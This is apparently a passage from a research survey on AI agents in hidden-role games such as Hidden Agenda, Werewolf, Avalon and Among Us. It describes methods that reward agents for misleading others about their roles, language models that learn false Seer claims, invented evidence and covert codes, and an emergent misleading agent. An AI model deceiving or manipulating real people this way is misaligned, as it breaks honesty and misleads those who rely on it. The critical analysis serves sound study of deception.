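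Theorists have solved only parts of Mafia and Werewolf. Brand gives provably optimal strategies for a game with a Detective, who can investigate other players, but only when the Mafia has a single member. Earlier work on that version had established only bounds. *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) computes an equilibrium for a game with a similar role, the prophet, after adding a rule that simplifies what players must reason about.

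People in all these games usually talk in front of the whole group and cannot run cryptographic procedures in their heads. Carminati and colleagues consider this case of public talk without cryptography especially important, but they do not know whether anyone can compute the game's value, even with unlimited time. Language models that play Avalon by arguing in public therefore have no theoretical standard of perfect play to be measured against yet.

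## What do agents without language learn when one player is a hidden opponent?

DeepRole plays Avalon with a programmed rule for updating its beliefs about players' roles. The agents in Hidden Agenda, a game with one hidden opponent among five players, have no such rule and no language. They see a small part of a two-dimensional world and must learn from other players' movements and votes whom to avoid. Kopparapu and colleagues trained one design of agent in ten separate runs. The hidden opponent came to dominate in five, and the other players did in the rest. Two further studies tested communication and deception more directly. One let Werewolf players send each other symbols with no set meaning, and the other gave a player extra reward for misleading others about its role.

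### The rules of Hidden Agenda

Four Crewmates and one Impostor move around a spaceship on a grid of 40 by 31 squares. The Crewmates collect fuel cells from rooms near the corners, carry at most two at a time, and drop them down a grate in the centre. The Impostor knows everyone's role and can fire a freezing beam that reaches two squares ahead and one to each side. A Crewmate hit by the beam can do nothing for the rest of the game. The Impostor must then wait before it can fire again. Players get random colours in each game, so they can't infer a player's role from its colour.

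A vote begins when a Crewmate outside the beam's reach sees the Impostor fire, or when 200 steps have passed since the last vote. The players move to a voting room for 25 steps. On each step they vote for someone or abstain, and they can see everyone's votes from the previous step. Only the votes on the last step count, and a player named by at least half of the active players goes to jail for the rest of the game. The votes on the first 24 steps therefore serve only as messages, and players have no other way to send them.

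The Crewmates win if they deliver enough fuel or jail the Impostor. The Impostor wins when only one Crewmate is still active, and the game is a draw after 3,000 steps. Each player gains 4 points for a win and loses 4 for a loss. Smaller rewards help the agents learn the basic skills. A Crewmate earns 0.25 points for picking up a fuel cell and 0.25 for depositing one. When the Impostor freezes a Crewmate, the Impostor earns 1 point and the Crewmate loses 1.

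Kopparapu and colleagues tried fuel targets of 32 and 40 cells. With a target of 32, Crewmates who complete the task earn small rewards for handling fuel that total 16 points. That averages 4 points each, as much as each earns for winning. The listed rewards include nothing for looking innocent or for identifying the Impostor, except that jailing it wins the game.

### Two designs of agent

The standard agent is an actor-critic. One part of its network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Training subtracts the critic's estimate from the reward that actually follows to get the advantage. Suppose the critic estimates that a Crewmate will finish with 1 point, but the Crewmate steps away from the Impostor and finishes with 4. The advantage is 4 − 1 = 3, so training makes that step more likely in similar positions. If the advantage is negative,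 the action becomes less likely.

The agent sees an 11-by-11 window of the map, mostly in front of it, along with its fuel load, the team's progress and the table of votes. It also has an LSTM memory, and a second training task trains this memory to distinguish moments close together in time.

The modified agent differs from the standard one in two ways:

- Its critic receives every player's true role and distance from the agent. With this information the critic can tell a bad decision from bad luck, which makes its estimates less noisy.
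- A small extra network tries to predict everyone's role from the agent's memory. Training reduces its errors by changing what the agent remembers, so the memory comes to hold evidence about roles.

The true roles are available only in training. During play, the actor runs without the critic or the extra network and has to rely on what it has seen. The prediction task resembles Hu and Foerster's auxiliary task for Hanabi, but with roles instead of cards.

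In each run, five agents learned together for a billion steps. One always played the Impostor and the other four were always Crewmates.

### Ten runs and three outcomes

The table shows how most games ended once training had settled.

| Usual ending | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor wins by freezing Crewmates | 10 runs | 5 runs |
| Crewmates win by voting the Impostor out | 0 runs | 3 runs |
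| Crewmates win by delivering fuel | 0 runs | 2 runs |

If both designs were equally likely to end with a dominant Impostor, a split as uneven as ten against five would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so the modifications probably helped the Crewmates. But the experiment does not show which of the two mattered, because Kopparapu and colleagues tested them only together. The frequencies of the three outcomes are also very uncertain. An outcome seen in two of ten runs is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 per cent.

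In the runs that Crewmates went on to win, the role-prediction network's errors fell sharply early in training, but by the end they were similar in all three groups of runs. Crewmates may need to recognise the Impostor before it becomes too efficient at freezing them, in which case learning to do so later would not help. Alternatively, surviving longer may make the roles easier to predict, because Crewmates see more of the other players. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving some Crewmates a network that already predicts roles well and checking whether they win more runs.

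### Why the losing side stops improving

Kopparapu and colleagues call the three outcomes equilibria, though not in the sense of Nash equilibria. They compare the outcomes to basins of attraction, a term from the study of systems that change over time. A ball released on hilly ground rolls into one of several valleys depending on where it starts, and small pushes don't get it out. Similarly, agents that start with slightly different random networks can end up with very different habits, which further training reinforces.

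A player that loses almost every game can stop improving. Suppose the Impostor has learned to freeze Crewmates so quickly that it nearly always wins. Whatever a frozen Crewmate does, it loses 4 points for the defeat and 1 for being hit, so the critic learns to expect about −5. Every action then has an advantage close to zero, and training no longer favours one over another. A successful defence might require the Crewmates to stay in pairs, recognise their attacker and vote together. If each of these happened by chance in one game out of 20, all three would coincide in one game out of 8,000. Even then, training would also reinforce every irrelevant move the Crewmates had made in that game. An Impostor that always goes to jail at the first vote has the same problem, because it never practises the later part of the game.

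Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, a better strategy may exist here, but the losing side has seen too little evidence of it to learn it. One could test this by fixing four of the trained agents and training a new player against them from scratch. If the new player did better than the agent it replaced, the outcome was not an equilibrium. The paper does not report such a test.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that all three outcomes are equilibria. If the four Crewmates acted as a single player and only winning counted, Hidden Agenda would be a two-player zero-sum game. All equilibria of such a game have the same expected result, so outcomes in which opposite sides usually win could not all be equilibria. Four separate Crewmates can get stuck in a poor equilibrium, as Hanabi players can, but it is impossible to tell from the win rates alone whether this happened or learning stalled.

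### Pairing and joint voting

Crewmates learned to deliver fuel and keep their distance from other players, and Impostors learned to chase Crewmates. In some runs, Impostors froze only Crewmates who were alone, and Crewmates moved in pairs. People who play Among Us also pair up, because an Impostor who attacks one partner leaves a witness.

To measure pairing, Kopparapu and colleagues played ten games with agents whose training had ended with Crewmates winning by delivering fuel. They recorded the average distance between every two players and how often the two cast the same final vote. They arranged the results with the Impostor first, the two closest Crewmates next, and the other two last. Two pairs of Crewmates stood out, and members of the same pair tended to vote alike.

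Selecting the two closest Crewmates as a pair weakens the evidence, because two of the four players would be nearer to each other than the rest even if they all wandered at random. The closeness of the remaining two is better evidence, since nobody selected them for it, but they may have been collecting fuel from the same room. The voting pattern is also ambiguous, because two players who stand together see the same events and may vote alike without having formed a partnership or influenced each other. A comparison with Crewmates who were equally close by chance would help, but ten games are too few for it.

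One game described in the paper shows how votes could carry information. The Impostor stays near the pink Crewmate, fires at it and misses. This starts a vote, but the others cannot tell which of the two fired. Most votes go to one or the other, and the group jails the innocent pink player. The Impostor then follows the green Crewmate, fires and misses again. Green votes for the Impostor on almost every step. The Impostor first votes for green, then switches to the blue Crewmate, who is wasting its vote on the jailed pink player. The purple Crewmate eventually joins green in voting for the Impostor. With four players active, two votes are enough to jail the Impostor, and the Crewmates win.

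A person playing the Impostor might accuse green to discredit the witness, but an agent that had only learned to vote for the nearest player would make the same choice. Kopparapu and colleagues call their account of the game a post-hoc interpretation, and they did not test whether purple changed its vote because of green's. They could have hidden the earlier votes from the players, or replaced them with random ones, and checked whether Crewmates voted less accurately. If accuracy stayed the same, the 24 steps of cheap talk would have conveyed nothing useful.

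### How far the findings extend

Kopparapu and colleagues searched for the game settings that would produce the greatest diversity of strategies. They varied the fuel target, the time between votes, the wait between shots and four kinds of extra reward, with two options for each, which allows 128 combinations. Because they were looking for diversity, their results show that a game of this kind can produce varied behaviour, but not that most such games do.

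They also ran each setting with only one random seed. This is risky because ten runs of their main experiment, all with identical settings, led to three different outcomes. A setting that seemed to favour the Impostor in its single run might have favoured the Crewmates in another.

Because the roles are fixed, Crewmates meet the same Impostor in every game of a run. They can learn to recognise its habits, such as the way it turns corners, without learning how Impostors behave in general. The Impostor, in turn, has to fool only the same four players. It also never plays as a Crewmate, so it has no direct experience of what a Crewmate sees or how one normally acts. Cross-play between runs would show how much of the agents' skill depends on this familiarity, as it did in Hanabi.

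Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, included a later version of Hidden Agenda in a collection of more than 50 multi-agent games. Researchers may train agents in these games as they like, but must then test them with players the agents have never met. The new version has a target of 32 gems instead of fuel cells, and the two teams' rewards are exact opposites. It comes with three tests:

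- The trained agents are Crewmates and face an unfamiliar Impostor that attacks at the first opportunity and takes little care to avoid witnesses.
- The trained agent is the Impostor among unfamiliar Crewmates who run away when it chases them but are not particularly good at detecting it or voting.
- Two trained Crewmates join two unfamiliar ones against an Impostor that hunts them.

These tests address the problem of fixed partners, but they require little concealment or detection. A careless attacker is easy to identify, and an Impostor hardly needs to hide its role from Crewmates who vote badly. A harder test would put a cautious Impostor against Crewmates who had learned to catch one.

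It is also unclear whether the original Impostors deceived anyone. An Impostor that attacks only isolated Crewmates keeps the others from learning something, but it does not necessarily make them believe something false. It could learn this habit simply because witnesses start votes. Kopparapu and colleagues measured rewards, how games ended and errors in role prediction, none of which separates deception from evasion. Fuel collection could have been a better measure. Any player can pick up and deposit fuel, but an Impostor earns nothing by doing so and brings the Crewmates closer to winning. If an Impostor did this only when others were watching, it would be hard to explain except as pretence. The paper does not report how often Impostors handled fuel.

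### Learned signals in Werewolf

Votes in Hidden Agenda have a built-in meaning because the last one counts against the player it names. In *RLupus*, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021) let Werewolf players send signals made of arbitrary symbols before they voted, and nothing in the rules connected a signal to a player, a role or an accusation. The researchers varied both the number of symbols in a signal and the number of values each symbol could take. With two symbols and three values, for example, a player can send 3² = 9 different signals.

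The villagers learned by reinforcement learning, while the werewolves followed hand-written rules. Brandizzi and colleagues tested groups of 9, 16 and 21 players and compared the learners with villagers who acted at random. Adding the signal made the villagers much more likely to win, but the benefit did not rise in proportion to the signal's length or the number of values it could take.

The win rates show that the channel was useful, but *RLupus* does not analyse what the villagers' signals meant. The villagers might have been naming suspects, agreeing on whom to vote for, or identifying themselves to each other. Agreeing on a target helps even if no villager knows who the werewolves are, because divided villagers can lose the vote to werewolves who all choose the same victim. A higher win rate therefore doesn't prove that the villagers had learned to deduce roles or share evidence.

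A follow-up suggests that identification was at least part of the answer. In *Emergent Password Signalling in the Game of Werewolf*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2022) let agents in the same environment communicate over several rounds. The agents developed a one-word vocabulary, which served as a password that showed who the werewolves were.

Suppose there are five possible words, the villagers always say the same one as a password, and a werewolf picks one at random. The werewolf gives itself away four times out of five in a single round. Over two rounds it passes with probability 1/5 × 1/5, or 4 per cent, so more rounds improve the test even though the villagers never say anything new. The villagers would need only one word because saying it already tells the others what they most need to know, which is that the speaker is a villager.

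The password works only if the werewolves cannot copy it. In RLupus, the werewolves' rules are fixed before the villagers learn, so Carminati and colleagues' password argument applies, and the villagers can look for any difference in how the two groups signal. A werewolf that learned alongside the villagers would soon start saying the same word. To keep communicating, the villagers would then need signals whose content is hard to fake, such as claims that other players can check.

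The RLupus result supports the claim that agents can invent a useful signal in a game with hidden enemies. But the werewolves were fixed, so they could not learn to deceive, and the villagers did not have to communicate while an opponent imitated them, which is the hardest part of communicating in Werewolf.

### Rewarding an agent for shifting beliefs

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) took the opposite approach and trained the deceiver. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, they gave a hidden player a bonus whenever its actions were likely to make others less certain of its true role.

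The game Rescue the General has three teams of soldiers on a map of 32 by 32 squares. In the main version, four blue soldiers know the direction of a general and try to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier does not know where the general is and tries to find and shoot him. One green soldier harvests trees and has no interest in either side's success. The soldiers can only move and shoot, and they never see more than six squares away. Red can see the team of any soldier within view, but blue and green cannot, so the blue soldiers have to cooperate without knowing which of the others are on their side.

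Red gains 10 points if the general dies, loses 10 if blue rescues him, and gains 5 if time runs out. Blue can earn up to 10 points for a rescue, including small rewards for reaching the general and moving him. Green earns a point for each tree.

The bonus comes from the same reasoning by which a hidden player raises or lowers suspicion. Suppose another player sees red take action a. Its belief that red is on the red team changes by the factor

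ρ = π_red(a | h) / Σ π_z(a | h) · P(z)

Here π_z(a | h) is the probability that a player on team z would take action a after history h, which is what the observer thinks the acting player has seen. P(z) is the observer's current probability that the player belongs to team z, and the sum covers the three teams. The action makes the player look more red if ρ is greater than 1 and less red if ρ is less than 1. The bonus is −log ρ, so it is positive only when the action weakens the observer's correct belief that the player is red.

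A blue observer with no evidence about another soldier would assign it a probability of 0.6 of being blue, 0.2 of being green and 0.2 of being red. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red soldier shoots towards the general 60 per cent of the time in some position, while blue and green soldiers do so 5 per cent of the time. Then

ρ = 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 3.75

The observer's suspicion rises from 0.2 to 0.75, and the bonus is −1.32. Red could instead walk towards the trees, which red soldiers do 10 per cent of the time, green soldiers 60 per cent and blue soldiers 20 per cent. In that case, ρ is 0.38, suspicion falls to 0.08, and the bonus is 0.96.

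Because of the history h, the calculation depends on what others know. If red shoots at the general but believes an observer doesn't know the general is there, the shot need not look suspicious to that observer. Red therefore has to estimate what the observer thinks red has seen. To avoid reconstructing whole histories, Aitchison and colleagues train a separate network, the deception module, to predict directly what each observer would expect the player to do as a member of each team. During training, the module can compare its predictions with the observers' actual ones. It is used only to calculate the bonus, so the agents don't need it after training.

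Under this formula, red gains almost nothing by trying to fool an observer who already knows the truth, because that observer will barely change its mind. But the logarithm rewards deception that has stopped being useful. Lowering an observer's suspicion from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent earns the same reward as lowering it from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, although only the second change is likely to affect what the observer does.

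### What the bonus achieved

Aitchison and colleagues trained four runs with the bonus for red and four without it, each for 300 million interactions. They set the bonus at roughly a quarter of red's reward so that red still had an incentive to win. Early in training, as in Hidden Agenda, one team sometimes became so dominant that the other stopped learning. To prevent this, the researchers removed a soldier from a randomly chosen team in half of the training games, which gave each side some games it could win.

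For the final scores, agents played opponents from all eight runs, so the results do not depend only on familiar opponents. The table gives the averages with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measure | Red without bonus | Red with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that blue gives to players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

Red's improvement is statistically significant, although it appeared only at the end of training. Red loses 10 points when the rescue succeeds and earns 5 or 10 otherwise, so its score of −8.71 without the bonus means that it prevented the rescue in roughly 6 to 9 per cent of games. With the bonus, it did so about twice as often, in 14 to 19 per cent of games, but it still lost most of them.

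The evidence that blue became more confused is weaker. The two averages differ by about 1.7 standard errors, which could be due to chance. Aitchison and colleagues also conclude that deceived blue players did worse than if they had seen nothing, because they calculate that a blue player who knows only its own role and the number of soldiers in each team would score 0.659. But 0.659 is well within the confidence interval around the deceived players' average of 0.617.

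The value of 0.659 is itself hard to reproduce. The paper averages probabilities geometrically, meaning that it multiplies them together and takes the appropriate root. For a blue player who is certain of its own role, this gives

(1 × 0.6³ × 0.2²)^(1/6) = 0.45

By this calculation, blue did better than counting alone, even against red players with the bonus. The way the paper treats dead or removed soldiers may explain the difference, but the paper gives only the final figure. The bonus probably made roles harder to identify, but it may not have left blue worse informed than a player with no evidence.

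The deception module produces the role predictions, but a separate network chooses blue's moves and never receives them. Red's bonus therefore rewards it for causing errors in predictions that don't affect blue's moves. This could explain why the predictions changed noticeably while the scores changed so little. It also makes the result weaker evidence of deception, which normally requires that the false belief affect the victim's choices. A better test would measure how often blue soldiers shot a teammate, spared the red soldier or let it follow them to the general.

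### Misleading behaviour without a bonus

Red did not learn to deceive from the game's ordinary rewards alone. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be less valuable to red than they expected, or useful but hard to discover. The second explanation fits the trap in Hidden Agenda, where learning stalls because agents almost never find a better strategy by chance. The bonus gives red feedback on every step, long before deception wins it a game. But red's score improved only slightly, so the first explanation may also be partly right.

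The green soldier, by contrast, acted honestly at first but became increasingly misleading during training, even though it had no bonus and gained nothing from either side's victory. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, that blue therefore began to treat green soldiers as enemies, and that green then had to hide its role to survive. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, red should start pretending earlier in training than green does, and green should stay honest in games without red.

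Whether or not that account is correct, green's behaviour shows that an agent can start misleading others without intending to exploit them. It may learn to hide its role because others react badly to it, sometimes after mistaking it for another agent. Aitchison and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which teams of robots competing for food evolved signals that drew rivals away from the food, although nobody had directly rewarded misleading behaviour.

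They also tried adding votes to remove players, as in Hidden Agenda, but dropped the idea because their agents never learned to use them effectively. Training may explain the difference. In Hidden Agenda, the role-prediction task shaped the memory that the actor used to vote, whereas in Rescue the General, the role predictions stayed in a separate network, so the agents had to learn from wins and losses alone whom to vote against. But the two games differ in many other ways, and no experiment has compared the two training methods in the same game.

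*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also used belief-based rewards, but in a simpler world where several cooperating agents and one adversary move among landmarks, one of which is the target. It varied whether each side predicted what other agents believed or what they believed about others' beliefs. In all these games, agents can mislead only by how they move, vote or choose a symbol. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) extended belief manipulation to natural language. *Lies We Can See* (2026) put agents that process both images and text into a version of Among Us built in Minecraft, where they can lie in a meeting about what they had just been doing.

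## What do language models learn when they are trained to win social deduction games?

A language model can accuse, argue and lie before it has played a game, because people do these things in the text it learned from. Training it to win means finding out which of the things it could say help it win. Some researchers train a program to choose among speeches the model has written. Others reward a message for its effect on the listeners' beliefs or votes. The trained agents win more often, but few of the experiments can show whether this comes from better reasoning about roles, better persuasion, or habits that work only in the groups the agents trained with.

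### Why free text makes learning harder

A two-player Hanabi agent chooses among 20 actions. In the version of Among Us that Sarkar and colleagues built, an agent can send a message of up to 20 tokens, each a word or part of a word. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, messages. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for a program to try them all. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the method behind DeepRole, keeps a record for every action, so it cannot handle free text directly.

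The result of a game is also weak evidence of whether any one sentence helped. If an accusation raised the village's chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent, a program would need about 5,000 games with the accusation and 5,000 without it to detect the effect from wins and losses alone. A player can vote correctly and lose, or vote wrongly and win because the others voted well. Sarkar and colleagues took a model that had already learned to identify impostors and trained it further with rewards for winning and completing tasks. The model soon lost the skill and voted for every player with equal probability.

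*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* reports similar trouble in six games. One player learned only from wins and losses while the others stayed fixed. Its win rate in Werewolf peaked at about 88 per cent and then fell to 38. In Avalon it rose from 23 to 39 per cent, but averaged only 25 over training. The best result was an average win rate of about 61 per cent in Secret Hitler, where players elect governments and watch which policies they pass.

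One exception was a model that always played the Assassin in Avalon. It improved steadily, while models that always played Merlin, an ordinary loyal player or the other Spy did not. The Assassin can win by naming Merlin at the end, so its result depends heavily on a single inference. During training, its messages shrank, often to a few words of agreement, and it concentrated on the final guess. Rewarding wins can therefore be enough when one decision largely determines who wins.

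### Choosing among ready-made speeches

In 2024, Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of free text by having a language model write the options and training a second, much smaller network to choose among them. They had noticed that language models make poor choices even when their reasoning is sound. In each of 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 explained that the best strategy is to choose at random, but it picked Rock too often across the games.

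Their Werewolf agent takes each turn in three steps:

1. The language model sorts what it has observed into facts, possible truths and possible lies. It also guesses each player's role and rates the player's reliability from 1 to 10.
2. The model proposes several different actions. For speeches, it writes one at a time and must make each strategically different from the ones before.
3. The small network compares the situation with each proposal and gives every proposal a probability. The agent then draws one.

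The small network learned by playing games with current and earlier versions of itself and with untrained language-model agents that followed fixed styles of play. The agent's own language model never changes, so the agent can learn to choose better speeches but not to write new kinds.

Training most clearly improved simple choices. On the first night, the Doctor's best choice is to protect itself. If the two Werewolves choose among the five other players with equal probability, they attack the Doctor with probability 1/5, or 20 per cent. From the Doctor's point of view, the probability for any other given player is 4/6 × 1/5, or about 13 per cent, because that player may be a Werewolf. The trained agent protected itself 94 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for an agent that used the language model without the trained network.

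The trained agent had the highest win rate on both sides in a tournament against four other designs, with 100 games per pairing. One of those designs learned to choose from a fixed set of 13 actions. Xu and colleagues then recruited 160 people, who each played ten games and knew which players were programs. The table gives the win rate of one player in a group of seven.

| Seventh player | Villager side, with six people | Werewolf, with six people | Villager side, with six trained agents | Werewolf, with six trained agents |
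|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 29% | 54% | 25% | 61% |
| Trained agent | 36% | 67% | 30% | 70% |
| Person | 38% | 66% | 28% | 67% |

Xu and colleagues describe this as human-level performance. Each figure comes from 100 games and has a standard error of about five points, so the test shows no clear difference between the agent and an average participant, but it could have missed a fairly large one. In games with people, the trained agent led the untrained one by about two standard errors with both sides combined, and by less on either side alone. This lead is still the best evidence in this area that training helps with unfamiliar partners, since the agent had never practised with people.

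Training explains only part of the agent's strength. When the language model itself chose among its proposals, the win rate against the full agent fell from 30 to 23 per cent on the village side and from 70 to 61 per cent as Werewolves. Having it write only one proposal made almost no further difference. Removing the hand-designed step that sorts truths from lies then lowered the win rate by another six or seven percentage points.

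### Turning speeches into strategies

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, also trained the language model itself. Their method reduces the endless variety of speeches to a short list of strategies that CFR can handle. It repeats three steps:

1. The model plays against itself and writes several different speeches at each turn. A program converts every speech into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups similar speeches for each role.
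2. The program treats each group as a single action and uses CFR to find a good strategy for this simplified game.
3. The program fine-tunes the model by comparing speeches written for the same situation and making those from the better groups more probable. The fine-tuned model then writes new speeches for the next round.

The third step favors speeches with lower regret, but under the paper's formula, as in DeepRole, a high regret marks an action that the agent should take more often. This discrepancy may be a mistake or an unstated change of sign.

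The speeches changed over three rounds. At first, some Werewolves admitted their role. That group of speeches disappeared, and new groups emerged in which Werewolves claimed to be the Seer and invented results, or defended their partner and cast suspicion on someone else. Seers began to accuse the Werewolves they had found and to ask all the villagers to vote together. No reward for lying was needed to produce the false Seer claims, because they helped the Werewolves win.

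All three versions of the agent played 100 games against the final version. Their win rates rose from 54 to 63 to 73 per cent as Werewolves, and from 18 to 23 to 27 per cent on the village side. Villagers' accuracy at identifying Werewolves also rose, from 59 to 72 per cent. But the later versions may have done better partly because the final version's speeches were like their own.

Against the same opponent, the 2024 agent won 69 per cent of games as Werewolves and 25 per cent on the village side. Xu and colleagues report margins of about ten points around these figures, so the newer method's leads of four and two points are weak evidence that it is better. All the players in the comparison were also programs.

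### Rewarding listeners and speakers

Sarkar and colleagues gave their agents feedback after every message. Their game has four crewmates and one impostor, and each surviving player speaks twice before a vote. Before the discussion and after each message, the training program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. The answers do not affect the game, but they show how each message changed the crewmates' beliefs.

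The program uses these answers in two ways. To teach listening, it minimises

L = −log π(q | τ)

where π(q | τ) is the probability that a crewmate with history τ gives to the true impostor, q. The loss is zero when the crewmate is certain and right. To teach speaking, it rewards a crewmate by

r = B(after the message) − B(before the message)

where B is the sum of these probabilities over all living crewmates. If three crewmates suspect the impostor with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, B is 1.0. A message that changes these to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 raises B to 1.6 and earns 0.6. The agents also receive rewards for winning and for completing tasks, and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's language. When this penalty was too weak, the discussions turned into random text.

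The small model had 1.5 billion parameters. Training it only to listen raised its accuracy at identifying the impostor from 20 to 62 per cent. A model with seven billion parameters improved from 22 to 65 per cent, so training mattered much more than size. Without training, both models won fewer than a fifth of their games. Models trained with the full method won about twice as often as those trained by reinforcement learning without the listening and speaking terms. Most of that gain came from listening. The speaking reward added relatively little, probably because models that had learned whom to suspect already tended to say so.

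These first tests used a fixed impostor. Sarkar and colleagues then trained new impostors against the crewmates, reversing the speaking reward to favour messages that led crewmates away from the truth. The impostors learned to imitate the crewmates' messages and accuse their accusers. The two sides trained in turn, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent across three runs, so their skill did not depend on facing a fixed impostor.

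An earlier version of the training, in which all the crewmates learned together, had produced much less useful skills. In some runs, the crewmates stopped talking and voted out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. In others, they all waited in the first room and voted out anyone who left. Both tricks were much like the password that villagers invented in RLupus, and they won nearly every game at first. Sarkar and colleagues prevented them by including one fixed crewmate that had been trained only to listen. This crewmate didn't learn the new habits, so the others could no longer use them to recognise the impostor.

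The speaking reward favours true conclusions, whether or not the evidence given for them is real. Crewmates often named the impostor and described something they had seen, such as a player leaving the room where the body was, but they also made up evidence. In one game, a crewmate accused Red of killing Blue, who was alive and spoke next. Red was the impostor, and the group voted Red out. Sarkar and colleagues are unsure whether such errors come from the method or from a small model's poor recall. The game records what each player observes, so one could test this by checking players' claims against that record and subtracting reward for false claims.

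### Separate rewards for reading and influence

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* trains the two skills separately before combining them. In the reading task, a model sees part of a game and earns a reward for predicting the hidden roles. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, rose from 55 to 78 per cent in Avalon. Three other models gained between 6 and 11 percentage points. The paper describes a fifth model's Avalon curve as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

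The same model's accuracy at different stages of the game is more informative. For Avalon, the table gives the share of players whose team the model predicted correctly. For Werewolf, it gives the F1 score, which is 1 only if the model names all the Werewolves and nobody else.

| Stage of the game | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, mission 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Avalon, mission 2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
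| Avalon, mission 3 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

At the start of training, the model did worse as evidence accumulated. By the end of training, it did better in the later stages than in the first. A model that had learned only how common each role is, or how to format its answers, would not show this pattern. But the figures come from one training run per game, and only matches still undecided reach the later days.

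The first influence task uses One Night Werewolf, a short version of the game with a single night and a single vote. The trained model plays the Minion, who knows which player is the Werewolf and wins if the Werewolf wins. The Minion picks an innocent player and earns reward when the others vote for that player instead of the Werewolf. The share of votes for the chosen player rose by 28.7 percentage points for one model but by only 2.1 for another. Four runs with Qwen2.5-7B gained between 7.0 and 26.3 points, so results also vary widely by chance from run to run.

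In the second task, the other players vote on an Avalon team before and after reading the trained model's message. The reward depends on whether the second vote has the result the message was meant to produce and on how many players the message swayed. All five models improved, by 10.6 to 21.3 points. Comparing two votes on the same proposal isolates the effect of a message far better than the result of a game does. Voting twice might itself lead players to change their minds, but that would not explain why the shift grew during training.

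Influence without good judgement can hurt a team, since a village player who persuades others to suspect an innocent villager helps the Werewolves. In a separate test without training, village players were prompted to write down their beliefs about roles, to plan how to influence the others, or to do both. With one small model, planning influence alone cut the village's win rate from 21 to 12 per cent, while doing both raised it to 34 per cent.

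### Training a whole side together

The paper's last method combines the two skills in complete games. One model controls every player on one side, with each seat seeing only its own information, while other language models play the opposing side and never learn. The reward for a game is

R = a · reading + b · influence + c · useful events − d · format errors − e · illegal disclosures

where a to e are fixed weights. The training program plays a group of comparable games and calculates each game's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group that averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a game that earns 0.6 has an advantage of 2, and training makes the messages and votes in it more likely.

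The trained side's win rate rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 in six-player Werewolf, from 10 to at least 95 in the nine-player game, and from almost zero to between 65 and 75 in Avalon. The paper treats winning as an independent test because the reward does not include it. But the useful events include voting out an enemy, which is how the village wins Werewolf.

The trained villagers then played 100 games against each of nine models that had not been their immediate training opponents. Their win rate ranged from 72 per cent against Kimi-K2.5 to 96 per cent against Qwen3-4B. The paper gives no results for untrained villagers against these opponents, and the trained villagers also used prompts that asked for beliefs and intentions, which had raised untrained models' win rates by three to 13 points. It is therefore unclear how much of the success came from training.

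A larger concern is that most of the players who follow a trained villager's suggestions are copies of the same model. They could have learned to recognise each other by a turn of phrase, as Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates did by their silence. Villagers using such a code would earn a high influence score and win nearly every game. The code would also work against unfamiliar Werewolves, who have had no chance to learn it. The paper does not report a test for codes, and its experiments did not include an untrained villager, with whom a code would fail.

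Evaluators who did not know which games involved the trained model also gave 178 ratings of complete nine-player games. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose from 1.43 to 2.52 for overall value and from 1.21 to 2.38 for strategic correctness. The evaluators could see the players' private reasoning, so these scores are evidence against the crudest codes. The scores are still low, however, and some may not come from people. The paper attributes all the ratings to invited human participants, but it also mentions a model evaluator from the same family as one of the opponents. If that model rated both games in each of the 74 matched pairs, only 30 ratings would be human.

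### Inference, persuasion or adaptation?

| Training method | What earns reward | Other players during training |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | Success in the game | Versions of itself and untrained agents with fixed styles |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Success in the simplified game | Copies of itself |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Correct suspicions, moving crewmates towards the truth, tasks and winning | One fixed crewmate, other learning crewmates, and impostors that later adapt |
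| *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, combined method | Correct suspicions, moving votes as intended and useful events | Copies on its own side, fixed opponents |

None of these methods rewards honesty. Sarkar and colleagues come closest, but their crewmates can earn as much reward for a convincing made-up claim as for reporting a real observation. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion's reward favours misleading the other players.

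The evidence is strongest for better inference, because three of the four projects measured it separately from winning. The evidence for better persuasion comes mainly from the repeated Avalon votes, in which all the listeners were language models. Adaptation to particular opponents may explain many of the win rates, and only Sarkar and colleagues tested this by training new opponents against their agents.

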